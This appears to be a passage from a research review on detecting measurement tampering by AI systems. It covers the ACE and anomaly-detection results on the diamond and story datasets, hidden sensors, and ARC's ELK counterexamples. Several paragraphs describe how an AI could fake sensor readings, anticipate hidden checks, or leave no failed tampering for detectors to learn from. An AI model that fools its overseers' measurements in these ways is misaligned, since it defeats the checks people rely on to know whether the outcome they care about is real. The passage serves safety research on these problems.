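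Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, used the diamond and story datasets again to test ACE, a method that does not need untrusted measurements. ACE trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted records. It then finds the untrusted records on which they already disagree most and trains them to disagree there more confidently. One classifier may learn to predict the measurements and the other the truth. Tampering in these datasets only hides bad outcomes, so the classifier that answers "no" when the two disagree should be the one that predicts the truth, and the researchers used this to tell them apart.

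In their tests, probing for evidence of tampering was still the best technique, scoring 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. They had expected scores closer to the original 0.95 and 0.86, and suspect that the order of the data and the random starting weights caused the difference. They therefore caution against comparing their scores directly with the earlier ones. ACE came within 0.01 of the best technique on the diamonds and clearly beat the simple methods on the stories.

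ACE would be most useful against a system that never leaves failed attempts behind, but it needs a lower bound on how often the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set this bound at 10%, which is about the share of fake positives in the untrusted data. In their other experiments, ACE did poorly when the bound was higher than the true rate, and someone watching a real system would not know that rate. They did not test text properties or function correctness, the two datasets where the original techniques struggled, so their high scores do not show whether any technique can solve them.

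A related approach flags any record on which a model's internal activity looks unlike its activity in trusted conditions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many versions of this approach on models with planted errors. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

### Fixed records and live episodes

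These records only partly resemble edited episodes. Running the diamond code changes the vault step by step, but the model receives the whole text at once, and nothing happens after the last measurement. The model predicts the sensor readings but never receives them, and it takes no action. A probe can therefore find information about the diamond, but nobody can check whether the model would act on it.

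Each diamond text contains every step of the tampering, so an ideal observer could run the code and know for certain whether the diamond is there. A detector that fails on these records has therefore failed to use the evidence it had. An edit to a simulator's memory leaves no such instructions, so a detector that recognises code for faking the shine reading may be useless when the diamond disappears while the camera is frozen.

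Nobody optimised the tampering in these datasets to escape detection. The diamond tampering came from hand-written templates, and GPT-4 wrote the deceptive stories from prompts. Roger and colleagues recommend training an agent that has an incentive to tamper, then testing whether a detector can train the tampering out of it. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a 2023 follow-up from the same group, gives reasons for optimism. Failed tampering may leave evidence, and a model may compute a set of agreeing measurements differently when they are faked. Critics replied in the discussion that training against a detector also rewards an agent for avoiding detection, which a capable enough agent would learn to do. The group hopes that tampering remains distinct inside the model even when its outward signs disappear. The fixed datasets cannot settle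 this, because the model has no incentive to hide the tampering in them.

Such training would also leave the best technique short of examples, because its probe learns from inconsistent measurements, and an agent that earns nothing for them will produce few. Roger and colleagues suggest having people create partial tampering, or training a copy of the agent to tamper in a safe environment. A simulator makes partial tampering easy, because the experimenter can remove the diamond and freeze one of three sensors. The experimenter could then train a probe on such episodes and test it on episodes in which the robber fools all three sensors, provided the agent has seen him do it.

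Other experiments included parts of this test, but none of them probed an agent for a variable that a sensor was misreporting. Parameshwaran and colleagues replayed a camera stream in a live simulation but did not probe the controller. Vakalis probed world models while every sensor worked. Li, Xu and colleagues planted a sensor shift that revealed a hidden answer instead of contradicting it.

### Holding a sensor back

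Keeping one sensor secret is another way to catch tampering. If the SmartVault learns to predict the camera footage and make it look right, while a hidden scale plays no part in its training, a plan that fakes the footage might still leave the scale reading "light". People could use the scale to check the finished system or to give more accurate answers when they train a reporter.

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") explains how this could fail. A capable model may detect the scale, or infer where people tend to put sensors from their past behaviour. The reporter can then predict the readings of every sensor and answer as a person who saw them all would. This need not take much more computation than predicting the camera's readings alone. The reporter doesn't have to identify which sensors exist, because it can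 include predicted readings for any that might.

One reply is to use the hidden scale only for a final check, so that training never rewards the system for satisfying it. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, since a system that can predict the check can still prepare for it. The approach also fails if the results guide development, because people who keep adjusting the system until it passes are selecting for systems that satisfy the scale, whether or not the diamond is safe.

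A more ambitious reply is to install sensors of random types in random places and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. People could then use the model to predict what thousands of imaginary sensors would show. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may distinguish imaginary sensors from real ones, and its training doesn't determine what it should predict for the imaginary ones. The correct prediction might even be a corrupted reading, if the system would have found and corrupted the sensor had it existed.

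People could also run new experiments afterwards, such as X-raying the vault, and let another AI help design them. But an experiment designed to produce evidence of tampering might do the tampering itself. Trusting only short experiments does not help much. Suppose tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps can be exposed in N steps. Exposing 1,600 steps of tampering would then take 150 steps, but an experiment could fake the evidence in an untouched vault in little more than 100, so the heavily tampered vault would look safer than the untouched one.

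The last of these counterexamples also applies to probing for evidence of tampering, which depends on failed tampering attempts resembling successful ones. An AI could build a device that cuts its own power if it departs from a planned sequence of 50,000 actions. A slightly altered plan would then produce no tampering, so a detector would have no visible failure to learn from. The Alignment Research Center claims that such cases are possible, not that they are likely, so simple hidden sensors may still catch many real systems.

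A simulator allows a direct test of the main objection, because the experimenter knows the true state whatever the sensors show. In one set of episodes, the agent sees the robber cover the lens with a photograph, take the diamond and leave the pedestal bare. In another, the robber replaces the diamond with a paperweight of the same weight, so the hidden scale still reads "heavy". A direct translator should report a theft in both sets, but a human simulator that predicts both the camera and the scale should report one only in the first.
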